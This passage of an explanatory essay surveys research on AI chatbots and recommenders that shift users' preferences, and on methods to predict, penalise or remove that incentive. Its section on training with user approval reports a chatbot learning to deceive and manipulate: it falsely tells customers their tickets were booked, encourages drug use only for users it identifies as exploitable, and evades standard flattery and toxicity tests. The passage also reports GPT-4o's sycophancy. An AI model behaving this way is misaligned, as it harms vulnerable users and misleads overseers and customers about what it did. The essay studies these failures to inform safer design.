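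*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a trial in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games daily for 21 days. The chatbot had no overall effect on loneliness or on people's relationships. A trial of that size could miss a modest effect, but the result suggests that a few weeks with a companion won't transform most people's social lives.

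### Training on users' approval

Even if chatbots have changed people's preferences only slightly so far, training could make them better at it. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested the effects of training a chatbot on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from its users, who were played by other language models. After each round of conversations, the researchers trained the chatbot to give more answers like those the users had approved of.

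The chatbot was almost entirely well behaved at first, but within a few rounds it was encouraging people who were tempted by drugs or violence, and telling customers that it had booked their tickets when the booking had failed. In another experiment, only 2% of the simulated users would reward bad advice. The chatbot learned to recognise them from descriptions of their character and gave harmful advice only to them. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language barely detected the change.

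Adding safety examples to the training data helped little, even when they made up three quarters of it. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations worked somewhat better, but it led the booking assistant to stop lying about failed bookings and start talking customers out of their trips instead.

Mostly, the chatbot exploited wishes that the users already had. When users were undecided, for instance about whether to try smoking, it came closer to changing what they wanted. It learned to leave out the drawbacks, and more of them went ahead. Even then, it worked by keeping them ignorant, and the researchers had designed the users to enjoy the result. The experiment therefore shows what a chatbot can learn from this kind of training, but not how much real people's preferences would change. Williams and colleagues trained the chatbot to look only one or two turns ahead, which confirms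 that a short planning horizon doesn't prevent manipulation.

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and users soon complained that it praised almost anything they said. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. It said that a new training signal, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had helped weaken the signal that kept flattery in check. People who tried the update before its release had seemed to like it, although some of OpenAI's own testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off. Approval in a short trial can therefore mislead a developer about what users want, but the episode doesn't show that the flattery changed anyone's preferences.

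### Predicting changes and penalising them

Before releasing a new system, developers could try to predict how it would change what its users want. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, train a model on records of what people saw and what they chose. The model estimates how those people's preferences have changed and simulates how they would change under a different recommender.

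The recommender is then rewarded for engagement as judged by three sets of preferences: those users have at the time, those they started with, and those they would have developed if shown random items. In effect, this gives equal weight to Bykvist's diagonal rule, Sidgwick's formula and Dorsey's ban on preferences that the choice creates. The sum resembles Pettigrew's weighted average, except that one of the selves it includes, the user of the random recommender, never exists. Carroll and colleagues present it as a way to hedge between standards.

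They tested the idea on simulated users, who tend to adopt whichever preferences are easiest to satisfy. These are the average scores for two recommenders that plan ahead:

| Preferences used to judge engagement | Ordinary recommender | Penalised recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Those users have at the time | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Those they started with | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Those they would have had with random items | −1.09 | 4.57 |

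The penalised recommender was trained to maximise the total, so it was bound to do better on that measure. The more informative result is that engagement, judged by users' preferences at the time, fell by about 30%, which a company might not accept.

The learned model ranked the recommenders correctly, but it gave too high a score to the ordinary one, which most needed checking. On the last row, it predicted a score of 2.05, when the true figure was −1.09.

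Real users would add a further problem, because a prediction that starts from their present preferences would treat an algorithm's earlier influence as part of what they naturally want. On X, the algorithm's influence carried over into people's chronological feeds.

### Removing the motive to change people

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, try to design a system that is neither rewarded nor penalised for changing its users' preferences. The system scores each action using the preferences its users would have developed under some default, so it gains nothing by making them easier to please.

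In one example, a robot is fetching an ice cream and a person is blocking the short path. Taking the short path is worth 10, while the long way is worth only 1 because the ice cream melts. An ordinary robot pushes the person into a river and takes the short path. A robot modified to calculate its reward as if the person would stay put gains nothing by pushing them, so it goes the long way. If the person falls in by accident, though, the modified robot will take the short path.

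Like Dorsey's principle, the method does not count the satisfaction of preferences that the system has created. But it limits the system's motives rather than specifying which changes are good for people, and it doesn't rely on a complete view of wellbeing. A system using it would leave Bob alone, because the only gain from converting him would come from satisfying his new preferences. The system could still make Derek a poet, because encouraging him serves the ambition he already has, and his later misery is a side effect.

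Side effects also limited the method in a simulation of a news recommender. The method slowed the drift in users' preferences compared with ordinary training, with little loss of accuracy, but did not stop it. The simulation assumed that people grow more interested in whatever they see, so even random recommendations changed their preferences. Farquhar and colleagues accept that their method is safe only where unintended influence does little harm. If X's algorithm was promoting conservative posts only because they were engaging, removing any incentive to change users' politics might have made no difference.

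### Asking people which changes they want

A system could instead ask people in advance how they would like to change. On a good day, Diana might say that she wants to become someone who enjoys exercise, whereas Bob would presumably refuse to become a conspiracy theorist. Their answers would separate two cases that look identical from the scores alone. This approach assumes that people's preferences about their own preferences have some authority, as Pettigrew suggests they do for Giang, who would like to care more about frivolity.

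Asking first helps less when people have no such wishes, like the contented child-free person, or when they can't foresee what a change would be like. For example, people's first impressions of a friendly chatbot poorly predicted how engaging they would find it a month later. Asking again every few months would bring back the risk of reward lock-in. The experiments on feeds, deactivation and chatbots don't test asking first, because researchers assigned the changes instead of letting participants choose them.

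### Measurements that are missing

As with the choice about chemotherapy, researchers need to compare what people want in advance, what they expect to want later and what they then do want. They could ask the same people how they want to divide their time between, say, friends, work and a chatbot, before they start using a system and again after a break from it. They could also ask in advance whether people would welcome a change in what they want. Before asking the second time, they could correct any false beliefs people had picked up. This would help researchers distinguish a change that people wanted beforehand from one they approved of only afterwards.

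Some of the answers would be more reliable if real money were at stake. *PRISM-X* (2026) asks people to bid for a weekly subscription to an AI assistant. Anyone who bids at least the cost of providing the service can buy it at that cost, so it is in people's interest to bid what the subscription is worth to them. Researchers could run the bidding before and after months of use, and ask people at the start to predict their later bids.

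Such experiments also need people whose preferences the system hasn't already influenced. The X experiment detected an effect only among the minority who had been avoiding the algorithm. Zhao and colleagues warn that first use of chatbots will become harder to study as the number of people who have never used AI shrinks.
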